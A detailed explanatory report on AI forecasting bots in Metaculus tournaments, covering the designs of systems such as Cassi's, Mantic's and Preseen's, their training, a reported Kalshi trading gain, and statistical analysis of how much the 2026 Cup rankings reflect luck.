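Cassi's system, which ranked above the other AI systems on ForecastBench in July 2026, uses most of the steps described so far. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) includes Cassi's account of it. The system writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current information through the search service Tavily, and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. When the paper came out, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 then wrote forecasts, and another model studied their reasoning and produced the final one. Cassi did not adjust the final forecast for calibration because it found that current models were already well calibrated.

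For questions taken from prediction platforms, Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price. If the two are far apart, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. This check improved the system's Brier score by almost 0.01. The AIA Forecaster gained about as much from seeing market prices, and with them it scored better than the prices alone, so it was not just copying the market. Cassi described the check for its ForecastBench system, and its bot in the Cup may work differently. By July, Cassi had improved how the system gathers and organises information but had kept the overall design, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

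In January, a much simpler system from xAI was tied with Cassi's. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question and its usual tools for searching the web, searching X and running code, then averaged eight forecasts. xAI let the model choose how to research the question, so the system needed few fixed steps.

Several developers in Metaculus's spring survey also came to prefer simple designs. One had come 20th in the fall with a bot that used two search services and three forecasts. For spring, this developer added more searches, moved forecasts further from 50%, blended them with the crowd's forecast and stopped the bot from forecasting without enough research. The bot fell to about 63rd. Another developer started with language models in 13 roles, including a proponent, an opponent and analysts, and ended up with two models and a better result. These are anecdotes, and most of the developers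 had no way to test one change at a time. But both fit Alur and colleagues' finding that an extra model can make a forecast worse.

### What surveys of bot makers found

Metaculus surveys developers after each season and compares their answers with their bots' scores. In fall 2025, 39 developers responded. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* covers 48 developers from spring 2026 and calculates correlations between practices and scores for the 42 whose bots answered at least 100 questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that a practice and a high score always went together, and zero would mean no relationship.

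| Practice | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Calculating base rates | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |
| Capping forecasts | 0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Spending more hours on development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Metaculus tested 33 practices in the spring season, and none had a statistically significant link with scores after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. In the fall, some practices had been more common among successful bots. Prize winners used an average of 1.75 research sources and other respondents used one. Among the top 15 winners, 40% calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half. The fall links with base rates and capping had disappeared by spring.

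The surveys also cannot show that a practice caused a good score. Winners have to respond to collect their prizes, so the sample contains too few weak bots. Developers with more money can afford more sources, more forecasts and better models together. Some practices may help only when developers carry them out well, which a questionnaire does not measure.

In the spring survey, the choice of language model had the strongest correlation with a bot's score. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had a correlation of 0.42 with scores, while using one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models had almost none. Metaculus's template bots allow a fairer comparison of models because they all use the same prompt. Among them, the bot using GPT-5.1 scored highest, ahead of the one using the newer GPT-5.2, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

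An earlier tournament shows that the model and the scaffold both matter. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that in the first quarter of 2025, the template bot with GPT-4o came 44th, second to last. A hobbyist's bot with better prompts and tools came eighth using only GPT-4o and its smaller version. The same template with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, came first.

Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in language models. In the fall 2025 bot tournament, the top five bots with scaffolds around GPT-5 beat the plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain bots using the best available models improve by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, a lead of 5 to 11 points equals about six to twelve months of progress, and the midpoint of 8 points equals about nine.

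The estimate is probably somewhat high for a typical good scaffold, because the five best bots of a season were likely lucky as well as skilful. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) adds that the gain appears only when the scaffold uses a strong model.

Some of the gain may also come from extra computing rather than clever design. Prize winners in fall 2025 called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with seven times for other respondents. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, which lets a model work longer before it answers, and all eight scored higher at the higher setting. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3 with no change to its scaffold, a gain within the range that Metaculus attributes to scaffolds.

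## Mantic's forecasting system

Mantic's bot has the usual separate stages for research and prediction. For its early Cup results, the company used general-purpose language models from other laboratories. It has since trained its own models on past questions. Its posts about that training are the most detailed public account of how one of the two leading bots in the Summer 2026 Cup might work.

### Founders, money and customers

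Toby Shevlane and Ben Day founded Mantic, a London company. Shevlane, the chief executive, spent two and a half years at Google DeepMind. According to the company, Day has a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and previously led research at a firm that used AI to improve steel production.

Mantic came out of stealth in August 2025 with $4 million in funding. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reports that the London venture capital firm Episode 1 led the round and that DRW, a trading firm with a venture arm, joined it. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article by an AI agent, dates the company's founding to 2024 and reports a $25 million round announced on September 18, 2026. Radical Ventures led that round, and the other investors included Microsoft's venture fund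 M12, Balderton Capital, DRW and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

Mantic announced its funding just after the Cup, but investors had probably committed the money before the win. Jack & Jill's *Member of Technical Staff at Mantic*, a recruitment advert online by May 2026, mentioned a major, unannounced seed round.

Mantic sells what it calls judgmental forecasting, which uses research and reasoning to predict events where there is too little data to extrapolate from, as in most of politics and diplomacy. UKTN (2025) describes the intended users as large companies and governments, which have rarely let superforecasters guide their strategy. Mantic's example question was whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz before 2027.

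Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published some of Mantic's forecasts and the written reasoning behind them in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The collection also includes forecasts from Preseen and a third company, FutureSearch. Expert forecasts cover only six events, so on other questions readers can compare the bots only with each other and with the Metaculus community.

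### From research to a probability

Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026, explains the design using the question of whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026. Research agents look for evidence such as a military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and the state of Venezuela's economy. The system summarizes their findings for a second language model, which makes the prediction.

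For a question with a deadline, the second model describes several scenarios that could lead to the event, gives each a weight and estimates when the event would happen under each. Software then uses a mixture model to combine the weighted estimates into a single curve showing the chance that the event will have happened by any given date.

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose the Venezuela question has three months left and the risk of an attack is constant within each scenario. The chance of an attack within t months is then 1 − e^(−t / average wait).

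| Scenario | Weight | Average wait | Chance within 3 months | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack already planned | 20% | 1 month | 95% | 19.0% |
| Slow escalation | 30% | 1 year | 22% | 6.6% |
| Threats only | 50% | 20 years | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The contributions add up to a forecast of about 26%. If two months pass without an attack, the same curve gives only about a 5% chance of one in the last month. An attack that was already planned would probably have happened by then, so the weight of the first scenario falls from 20% to less than 4%.

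A bot could use such a curve to lower its forecast every day without doing new research, which would help in a contest that rewards frequent updates. The curve also keeps forecasts for different deadlines consistent, since the chance of an attack by March can never be lower than the chance by January. But the result still depends on the weights, which the language model sets by judgement.

### Training on past questions

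In its March post, Mantic described testing whether a model trained specifically to forecast would do better in the prediction stage. It started with gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download and modify, and trained it on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date. Mantic generated the questions with language models, and they covered August 2024 to December 2025. The base model's knowledge ended before that period, so it could not have memorised the answers.

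Mantic trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of from examples of good answers. Before training, Mantic ran the research stage for every question and saved the briefs. The model then wrote eight forecasts for each question, and the training program scored each forecast against the actual outcome. The program then adjusted the model to make the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely.

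Mantic based the reward on the Brier score. It also tried the logarithmic score but found training less stable, probably because one very bad forecast can outweigh the rest. A forecast of 1% for an event that happens has a logarithmic score of −4.6, while the Brier penalty can never exceed 1.

The test used questions from Metaculus's bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025. Mantic measured accuracy with a baseline score, which is 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. The last column below shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct outcome on every question to earn each score.

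| Forecaster | Baseline score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 18.8% | 22.3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 38.6 | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 45.8 | 69% |

The 18.8% in the first row is the share of similar questions that had resolved yes in the previous tournament. Training improved the model by 7.2 points, equivalent to about 5 peer points per question. The trained model was slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the test.

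Mantic's research briefs and its software for building scenario curves mattered more than the training. Without them, the model gained only 3 points from training and never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with them.

The trained model was most useful in combination with others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro make similar forecasts, so averaging them cancels few errors. The trained model was about as accurate but made different mistakes. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace, followed by the trained model. Mantic appears to have chosen and scored this combination on the same questions, so its advantage would probably be smaller on new ones.

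Another weakness of the test is that the model may have learned in training about some of the events it was later asked to predict. Mantic kept the test questions out of the training set, but the training questions ran until December 2025, months after the test questions, and a brief written for an autumn question could mention events from the spring or summer. Mantic considered testing on the Fall 2025 tournament instead, which would have reduced this risk, but judged that its questions were worse at separating strong forecasters from weak ones.

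Mantic and its host, Thinking Machines Lab, also had a commercial interest in good results. Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, the service Mantic used to train the model, and Eclibra lists the lab among Mantic's investors.

### One agent for research and prediction

In November 2026, Thinking Machines published Mantic's account of a newer agent that does its own research and makes the prediction. Its base model, Inkling 2 Small, has 594 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it uses only 17 billion of them at a time, which makes it cheaper to run.

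Good training questions were scarce. Mantic counted about 848,000 questions with numerical answers that had resolved in 2026 on Metaculus and two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi. Removing duplicates left 304,000. After Mantic removed questions about sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices, 6,600 remained, and 3,900 were left after it dropped trivial questions such as how many views a video would get. Mantic therefore had language models write 45,000 questions from the news. One was how many vessels Japan's Foreign Ministry would report as remaining in the Persian Gulf by June 30, 2026. Training on these questions also improved the agent's forecasts on questions from the public platforms.

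An agent that searches the web during training could easily find the answer to an old question. To prevent this, Mantic's search tools return only information that was available on the date of the forecast. For example, the company keeps its own copy of Wikipedia's full revision history, so the agent can search Wikipedia as it stood on any past day. Storing the data also saves time. Mantic estimates that the training run would have taken about nine years if it had fetched everything from outside services within their usage limits.

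Mantic also changed the reward, returning to the logarithmic score but addressing a problem with learning from single outcomes. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 95% will score better than one of 80% four times out of five, even though it scores worse on average. A model that learns from one outcome per question therefore often receives a higher reward for overconfidence. In Mantic's own simulation with a numerical question, the overconfident forecast scored better 60% of the time, although the calibrated one scored much better on average.

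To address this, Mantic mixed the score from the actual outcome with a second score based on a reference forecast from a group of leading models working on the same question. The second score is what the agent's forecast would get on average if the reference forecast were exactly right. In the example, suppose the reference forecast is 75%, the two scores count equally, and the event happens.

| Forecast | Score from the outcome | Expected score under the reference | Mixed reward |
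|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.22 | −0.57 | −0.40 |
| 95% | −0.05 | −0.79 | −0.42 |

The 95% forecast scores better on the outcome alone, but the 80% forecast scores better under the mixed reward. The disadvantage is that the reference pulls the agent towards the leading models' forecasts, including any mistakes they share. That could reduce the independence that made Mantic's earlier model valuable when combined with others.

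Mantic tested the agent on 200 numerical questions with forecast dates after September 15, 2026, Inkling 2 Small's knowledge cutoff. The agent was roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its medium setting and cost one-fifteenth as much per forecast. A sample of 200 questions could be too small to detect a modest difference in accuracy, but the saving is large enough that a customer can ask for many more forecasts on the same budget.

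As a demonstration, Mantic produced 100,000 forecasts of the 2027 revenue and earnings per share of every company in the S&P 500. It forecast each figure under 50 economic and political scenarios, once assuming the scenario would happen and once assuming it would not. No team of superforecasters could produce this many forecasts at a reasonable price. The accuracy of the forecasts is unknown, and about half can never be scored because one of the two assumptions about each scenario will turn out to be false.

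Mantic cannot have used this agent in the Cup, because Inkling 2 Small came out on November 5, after the season ended. Mantic used no specially trained models for its Cup results up to Fall 2025. It had a trained model by March 2026 and could have used it in the summer, but Eclibra reports that the company's blog also mentions GPT-6 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 as base models. The win is therefore weak evidence that special training is necessary.

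### Tournament record

Mantic rose from eighth place in the Cup to the top two in a year. In between, it came fourth in Fall 2025, when it says it also beat the Community Prediction and most of the participating professional forecasters. Fourth place put it ahead of 99% of the human entrants, but only about 90% of the committed ones.

Mantic says it was one of two AI systems that beat every human in Summer 2026. Eclibra goes further and reports that Mantic won outright, against 676 people and on about 60 questions. An outright win is plausible, but Eclibra is a weak source for it because its headline calls all 676 people superforecasters, although anyone could enter.

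Mantic's bot trailed laertes by 127.6 points on August 20 and would have had to close that gap to take first place. It could have done so with two questions on which it consistently gave the correct answer twice the probability that laertes did.

The bot tournaments offer a larger sample of questions and less advantage from constant updating. In Spring 2026, Mantic's bot came fourth of 173 on 297 scored questions. The top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, with margins of error typically above 4 points in either direction, so fourth place was hard to distinguish from first or tenth. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots, including two of the top three, so Mantic had no clear lead over them despite its funding.

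These results do not support the recruitment advert's description of Mantic as "the world's most accurate AI forecasting system". Three bots finished above it in the spring tournament, and Preseen's bot came third in the Spring 2026 Cup. Mantic's system may have been the most accurate, but the ranking was too close to establish that.

Shevlane was more careful in a November 2025 interview with de Neufville in *Telling the Future*. He predicted that within a few months it would no longer be clear that systems like Mantic were worse than human professionals. That was a bold forecast, because a team of the best bots had lost to Metaculus's Pro forecasters by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson found that by Spring 2026 the deficit had shrunk to 1.25 points, too little to show that the Pros were better. Shevlane was therefore right about the bots as a team, but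 the case for any single bot was weaker, since Pros held nine of the top ten places when Metaculus ranked bots and people individually that spring.

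## Preseen's forecasting system and its trading

Until the summer of 2026, Preseen had a better public record than Mantic, although its two founders were its only staff. One of them reports making about $1.9 million on the prediction market Kalshi, starting with $35. Two of the main sources on the company have ties to it. Aditya Agarwal led South Park Commons' investment in it, and de Neufville works with it.

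### How the company began

Veniamin Veselovsky and Theo Summer run Preseen. Veselovsky studied language models as a doctoral student at Princeton, where he met Benedikt Stroebl. In 2025 he and Stroebl started a company. According to *Rid*, a profile by Y Combinator, the start-up programme that backed them, customers texted a photo of something they wanted to sell, and AI agents researched the item, advertised it and negotiated with buyers.

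The company soon changed direction. A later Y Combinator profile, *Chestnut Forty*, lists it under that new name, with Veselovsky as the only founder. The profile describes it as an AI forecasting company for "global macro events", which are political and economic events large enough to move markets. The company is now called Preseen, but one of its bots is still called Preseen-Chestnut.

Theo Summer came to forecasting separately. According to *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026), Summer built a forecasting tool on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 and threw it away because it made too many mathematical errors. The 2022 date is probably wrong, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In 2025 he rebuilt the tool, won Metaculus's fall bot tournament with it and quit his software job.

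Agarwal tells this story to show that forecasting bots have become practical. The story also suggests that much of the improvement came from better language models, which Preseen's rivals can use too.

### Agents that read primary records

A customer gives Preseen a question with a deadline and gets a probability about fifteen minutes later. The system then keeps the forecast up to date. According to NeuronFeed's profile *What Preseen does*, the system can also forecast quantities, and it updates forecasts anywhere from daily to monthly. Several AI agents, which the company calls "scientists", work on each question in parallel, using primary sources such as market prices, government data and scientific registries. The system merges their conclusions into one calibrated forecast.

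Primary sources can matter, as in the Cup question about Ethiopia's election. Preseen's agent read the Amharic PDFs directly, while a bot that searched only English-language news would have had to wait for a journalist to read them. Patience was useful on the question about the Pope's travels, since few people would follow Vatican newsletters for weeks to answer one question.

De Neufville, who describes both cases, does not report how many points the bot gained from them. He also notes that AI agents cannot read some web pages that people can, particularly those that rely on JavaScript. But the two cases led him to think that subjective judgement matters less in forecasting than he had believed. He now thinks people often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, and an AI agent doesn't need that shortcut.

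Preseen also collects data before anyone asks a question. Veselovsky spent months building software that gathers satellite images, procurement records and data published by governments, and converts them into a common format. Less obvious sources include diplomats' flights and enrolment at international schools. Before announcing anything, a government preparing for a crisis might send diplomats home, and their children would leave school.

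Agarwal reports that this system flagged unusual Russian flights in December 2025, before any public report of them. He does not say what the flights meant or whether the alert improved a forecast. A system that watches thousands of sources will find something unusual on most days, so its value depends on how often its alarms are false.

Running several agents helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each agent's error has the same typical size and any two agents' errors have a correlation of r. If the system averages n agents, the expected squared error, as a share of a single agent's, is:

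r + (1 − r) / n

Averaging the forecasts of five agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 leaves 84% of a single agent's expected squared error, compared with 36% at a correlation of 0.2. At 0.8, even a thousand agents could not bring it below 80%. Preseen tries to keep the correlation low by having agents work separately on primary records. If they all run on the same language model, they will still share some of its mistakes.

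Merging the agents' conclusions takes more than averaging them, because the agents may have read different records. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance. One agent finds flight data that double the odds, and another finds procurement records that independently double them again. Each agent reports 67%, so the average is also 67%. Together, the two findings put the odds at four to one, or 80%. But if both agents had found the same evidence, 67% would be right. The system therefore has to work out how much the agents' evidence overlaps. Agarwal compares merging the conclusions to combining the views of a panel of analysts, but does not give a formula.

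The last requirement is calibration, which Agarwal says a company must demonstrate over hundreds of resolved questions. If a perfectly calibrated bot gives 80% to each of 100 independent events, the number that happen will usually fall between 72 and 88 by chance, and a serious bias could go unnoticed in a smaller sample.

Agarwal considers the growing stock of resolved questions Preseen's strongest protection against competitors, because the company can learn from each one. But a bot tournament provides only about 300 scored questions a season and the Cup about fifty, while Mantic generated 45,000 questions to train its latest agent. Preseen would need a much larger source of questions for this to be a lasting advantage. In November 2026, Alexander estimated that general-purpose models were only about six months behind the specialized systems of companies such as Preseen.

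The product was still in early access in July 2026. Agarwal lists trials at a financial data and media company, several of the largest hedge funds and a manager of alternative assets, but does not name them. Some of Preseen's forecasts are public, including those in Bright Line Watch's collection. Preseen produced its yes-or-no forecasts for that collection on July 8, three weeks after Mantic, so it had more recent news. Any comparison of the two companies' accuracy on those questions would have to account for the difference in timing.

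### A strong year and a poor summer

Preseen's results up to the summer of 2026 were consistently good:

| Contest | Place | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Bot tournament, Fall 2025 | 1st | 134 or 164 bots |
| Bot tournament, Spring 2026 | 2nd and 5th | 173 bots |
| Metaculus Cup, Spring 2026 | 3rd | 1,130 humans, plus bots |
| Market Pulse, second quarter of 2026 | 1st | humans and bots |
| Metaculus Cup, Summer 2026, in early July | 40th | more than 600 humans, plus bots |

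The fall winner was Theo Summer's own bot, which predates his work with Veselovsky. Agarwal counts 164 bots in the field and Metaculus counts 134, perhaps because one count includes bots that registered but hardly took part. Either way, the win is good evidence for the design, because the top five bots that season were well ahead of a plain GPT-5 bot.

Preseen entered two bots in the spring bot tournament. Preseen-Atlas came second and Preseen-Chestnut came fifth, one place behind Mantic's bot. Both Preseen bots averaged about 18.3 points per question, close to the winner's 18.9. Their totals imply that Chestnut ranked lower because it answered only 228 of the 297 scored questions, while Atlas answered 290.

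The same thing happened on the 99 questions that Pro forecasters also answered. Metaculus ranked people and bots individually on these, and Atlas came 11th, Chestnut 15th and Mantic's bot 19th. Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, more than any other bot in the top twenty and more than six of the ten Pros. But it answered only 71 of the 99 questions, and its margin of error was about 12 points. It could have been the best bot in the field, or an ordinary one that happened not to answer the questions it would have got wrong.

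Chestnut was also the bot that *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in 40th place early in the summer Cup. Many questions were still open, so a few good results could have raised its rank again. Chestnut had missed nearly a quarter of the questions in the spring bot tournament, so missed questions may have contributed to its low rank in the Cup.

Accounts of the final result do not give Preseen's place. Five bots were in the top ten on August 20. None of the three in the top five had Preseen's name, but either of the two in places six to ten could have been Preseen's. De Neufville's article from that week suggests that neither was, because he used Preseen's third place in the spring to illustrate the progress of AI forecasting and would probably have mentioned a high place in the current season too. Preseen's bot could still have climbed to fifth by the end, because the name of the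 bot that finished there is not public.

### Why the Cup win was still a first

The September win was a first for the Cup, but Preseen's bot had already beaten a human field in Market Pulse. That field included MarcosO, one of the best human forecasters in the spring Cup.

The contests test different abilities. Metaculus created Market Pulse to find out whether a crowd's forecasts contain information useful to traders. One example question in *Market Pulse Challenge 25Q3*, the announcement of an earlier round, asked how high the VIX, an index of expected swings in US share prices, would rise over the following weeks. Others asked about the quarterly revenue and earnings of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD.

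Public numbers give forecasters much of what they need for such questions. Analysts publish revenue estimates, and their past errors show how wide the forecast should be. Option prices contain a similar estimate for volatility. The skill is in turning these numbers into a well-shaped probability curve and revising it often, which software is well suited to do. In its announcement of the summer 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus warns developers that Market Pulse bots must handle groups of related numeric questions and update their forecasts continuously.

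Nobody publishes a similar estimate of where the Pope will travel. Cup questions vary much more, and forecasters often have to decide which facts matter before they can calculate anything. The spring test against Pros is consistent with this difference, though the samples were small. The team of ten bots beat the Pros by 3.5 points per question on numeric questions, but lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice ones.

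Developers also had more reason to build for Market Pulse, because bots could win a share of its $7,500 prize pool. The Cup is Metaculus's most popular tournament among people, so winning it probably meant beating more of them.

### From $35 to $1.9 million

A Kalshi contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents implies a 40% chance. A trader with good reason to think the chance is 50% can expect to profit by buying. According to Agarwal, Theo Summer turned $35 into roughly $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, before Preseen was a company.

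That is a growth of about 54,000 times, or nearly 16 doublings. Seven months is about 213 days, so the money doubled every two weeks on average, or grew by a factor of 4.7 each month. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* rounds the final sum to $2 million and calls the growth 100,000-fold, which would have required $3.5 million. At a steady rate, the balance would have grown like this:

| Months of trading | Balance |
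|---|---|
| 0 | $35 |
| 1 | $166 |
| 2 | $790 |
| 3 | $3,700 |
| 4 | $17,800 |
| 5 | $84,000 |
| 6 | $400,000 |
| 7 | $1,900,000 |

The Kelly formula, a standard rule for deciding how much to bet, provides a way to compare the growth with forecasting scores. Suppose a trader gives an event probability p and the market price implies q. A trader who follows the formula multiplies their money by p / q if the event happens and by (1 − p) / (1 − q) if it does not. Metaculus's head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the same ratio. Growth of 54,000 times is therefore equivalent to beating the market's forecasts by a total of about 1,090 head-to-head points.

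For example, if a contract is priced at 40 cents and the event has a true chance of 50%, a trader following the formula bets a sixth of their money. Their total then grows by 25% or shrinks by 17%, which is worth about 2 points on average. Reaching $1.9 million would take about 530 bets like this, or two and a half a day, if each bet settled before the next was placed and there were no fees. A bot could research that many mispriced contracts, which few people could do.

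The balance probably grew faster at first than the table shows, and more slowly later. With $100,000 in the account, each of these bets would be about $17,000, enough to move the price in a small market. The founder told Alexander that he could not repeat his results because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

### How strong the evidence is

Any one trader is unlikely to turn $35 into $1.9 million by luck alone. If every price on Kalshi were exactly right, no strategy could raise the average outcome above $35, so the chance of reaching $1.9 million would be at most 35 divided by 1.9 million, or about 1 in 54,000.

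That calculation changes if many people try. Among 100,000 people who each gambled $35 as aggressively as possible, one or two might reach $1.9 million without any skill. People would hear about those winners but not about the others, who would have lost only $35. It is more plausible that luck helped at the start and the later gains came from skill. The chance of turning $35 into $3,500 by luck is at most 1 in 100, and many people would risk $35 on that. The chance of turning $3,500 into $1.9 million by luck is at most about 1 in 540.

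Agarwal and Alexander both report the story, but their accounts are not independent, since both probably heard it from the founders. Agarwal had reason to check it before investing, but now has an interest in promoting it. Alexander has no reported stake in the company and simply says he believes the claim. NeuronFeed repeats the company's statement that it ranks high among Kalshi's all-time traders. A high ranking would support the size of the profit, but not the $35 starting balance.

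Account statements could show whether he added money along the way, but not whether he had earlier accounts that lost everything or how many other traders tried the same approach and failed.

It is also unclear how much of the profit came from AI. Alexander writes that the founder's AI made the money, while Agarwal credits Theo Summer and does not mention a bot. A person who chose the markets and used AI for research could have made the same trades. Neither source gives the dates or the contracts, so readers cannot compare the trades with what his forecasting tool could do at the time. Preseen's tournament results are better evidence for its system, because Metaculus recorded the bots' forecasts before the outcomes were known and scored both good and bad ones.

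## How much of the result could be luck

A season of the Metaculus Cup has about fifty or sixty questions, which is enough to tell a strong forecaster from a weak one but not enough to rank several strong forecasters reliably. The September result is therefore much stronger evidence that the leading bots forecast well than that they forecast better than the humans ranked just below them.

### One surprise can reorder the leaders

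A single surprise could have changed the order of the top five on the August 20 leaderboard that de Neufville reproduced, where 128 points separated first place from fifth. Suppose two entrants agree on every question except one, where the first gives an event a 5% chance and the second gives it 30%. The second entrant gains 179 points on the first if the event happens and loses 31 if it doesn't.

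In the spring 2026 bot tournament, for example, Metaculus ranked Mantic's bot fourth on the full set of 297 questions. On the 99 that Pro forecasters also answered, it came ninth among the bots, one place behind Panshul42, which was not in the top ten on the full set. The Cup has about half as many questions in a season as that smaller set.

### How much a season's total varies

Mantic's bot averaged 12.9 peer points on the 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.7 to 21.1. The width of that interval shows how much the bot's score varied from question to question. The interval extends 8.18 points either side of the average, which for 99 questions is 1.98 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of 99. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically fall from their average, is therefore:

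8.18 / 1.98 × √99 ≈ 41 points per question

If scores on different questions are independent, the standard deviation of a total grows with the square root of the number of questions:

41 × √50 ≈ 290 points

A bot with enough skill to earn 500 points in an average season would finish between 210 and 790 in about two seasons out of three, which is a standard deviation of about 290 points. For a season of sixty questions, the standard deviation would be about 320. The same calculation gives standard deviations of 28 to 50 points per question for the other 19 bots and Pros at the top of the ranking, so Mantic's bot was not unusually erratic.

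Accounts of the Cup's final result give places but not points, so the August 20 leaderboard is the best available comparison. On that date, each of the top five led the next entrant by 40 points or less, which is under a seventh of 290.

The winner of a large contest is also likely to have been lucky, because first place goes to whoever had the best season. The table below shows the top five totals expected from luck alone among fifty equally skilled forecasters who would each average zero points over many seasons.

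| Place | Luck alone, standard deviation 290 | Luck alone, standard deviation 145 | Actual points on August 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 652 | 326 | 661 |
| 2 | 538 | 269 | 621 |
| 3 | 472 | 236 | 588 |
| 4 | 425 | 212 | 557 |
| 5 | 386 | 193 | 533 |

With a standard deviation of 290, luck alone could produce a leading score about as high as the real one, though the scores below it would probably be lower than the real ones. With half that standard deviation, luck alone could not produce a leading score close to the real one. The leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of skill unless scores in the Cup vary much less than scores in the spring test.

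### Why the estimate may be too high

Scores probably vary less in the Cup than in the spring test, because the spring test scored each forecast at a single moment, while the Cup averages scores over the whole time a question is open. Entrants often disagree most when a question opens and converge as the answer becomes clear. If their disagreements shrank steadily to nothing by the closing date, the average score would vary about half as much as the opening score, as in the third column. But a better forecaster's advantage would shrink too, so averaging over time does not necessarily make the ranking more reliable.

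The gap between two strong forecasters also varies less than their separate totals suggest, because they tend to gain and lose points on the same questions. If most entrants overestimate the chance of a war, everyone who gives a lower figure gains points when no war happens, and the gaps between them hardly change. The next table uses the spring estimate of 41 points per question and assumes that one entrant is truly 2 points per question better than another, or 100 points over a season.

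| Correlation between the two entrants' scores | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that the weaker entrant finishes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 410 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 290 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 183 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 130 | 22% |

The correlation between the Cup's leaders is unknown, but Metaculus's comparison of a team of ten bots with a team of ten Pros gives a rough lower limit for the variation. The 95% interval for the difference between the teams ran from −4.87 to 2.37 points per question, which implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, or 128 points over fifty questions. Two individuals would normally differ more, because combining ten forecasts removes many individual errors. The 128-point estimate equals the gap between first and fifth place on August 20.

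At a correlation of 0.8, it would take about 650 questions to detect a true difference of 2 points per question with the usual 95% confidence. The Cup has fifty questions a season and three seasons a year, so reaching that number would take more than four years, and developers would have replaced the bots' language models several times by then.

If the best entrant were 2 points per question better than each of nine equally good rivals, again with a correlation of 0.8, it would win only about 27% of seasons.

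### Linked questions

The estimate of 290 points assumes that the questions are independent, but some are not. The Summer 2025 Cup included questions about the winner of the Tour de France and the opening weekend of a Superman film, according to an article that Gardner quotes in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*. Those two results are unrelated. But a season may include several questions about the same war, and an entrant who misjudges the war will probably do badly on all of them.

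If ten of the fifty questions concerned one conflict, and an entrant's scores on them had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the standard deviation of the season's total would rise from 290 to about 400. The fifty questions would then provide only as much information as 26 independent ones. Metaculus did not reduce the weight of linked questions in the Cup's predecessor in 2025.

### More bots, more chances to win

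Bots may also win more often because more of them enter. Wilson counted 274 in Metaculus's summer bot tournament, up from 173 in the spring. Five of the top ten entrants in the Cup on August 20 were bots. If those ten were equally skilled, a bot would have a 50% chance of winning and bots would take the top two places 22% of the time, so that part of the September result would be unsurprising.

Metaculus warns that comparing more individuals makes it more likely that luck will put one of them in the wrong rank. The problem is worse when one developer runs several bots, since the developer can advertise whichever does best. Suppose a developer enters several equally good bots whose scores have a correlation of 0.9. Over fifty questions, the best of two would be expected to finish about 50 points above their true level, which is more than the gap between first and second on August 20. The best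 of five would be expected to finish about 105 points above it.

Preseen's two bots in the spring bot tournament had almost identical averages but came second and fifth. Whether any developer entered more than one bot in the Summer Cup is unknown. The leaderboard does not list who built laertes, so the three bots in the top five on August 20 may not be from three separate developers.

### Who did well twice

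Repeated success is better evidence of skill than a single high score, because luck does not carry over from one season to the next. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* names two humans and two bots that were in the top ten in the spring and again in early July. The table adds their positions on August 20 and those of Preseen-Chestnut, whose results were much less steady.

| Entrant | Type | Spring 2026 | Early July | August 20 |
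|---|---|---|---|---|
| laertes | bot | top ten | top ten | 1st |
| benshindel | human | top ten | top ten | 2nd |
| manticAI | bot | top ten | top ten | 5th |
| MarcosO | human | top ten | top ten | below 5th |
| Preseen-Chestnut | bot | 3rd | 40th | below 5th |

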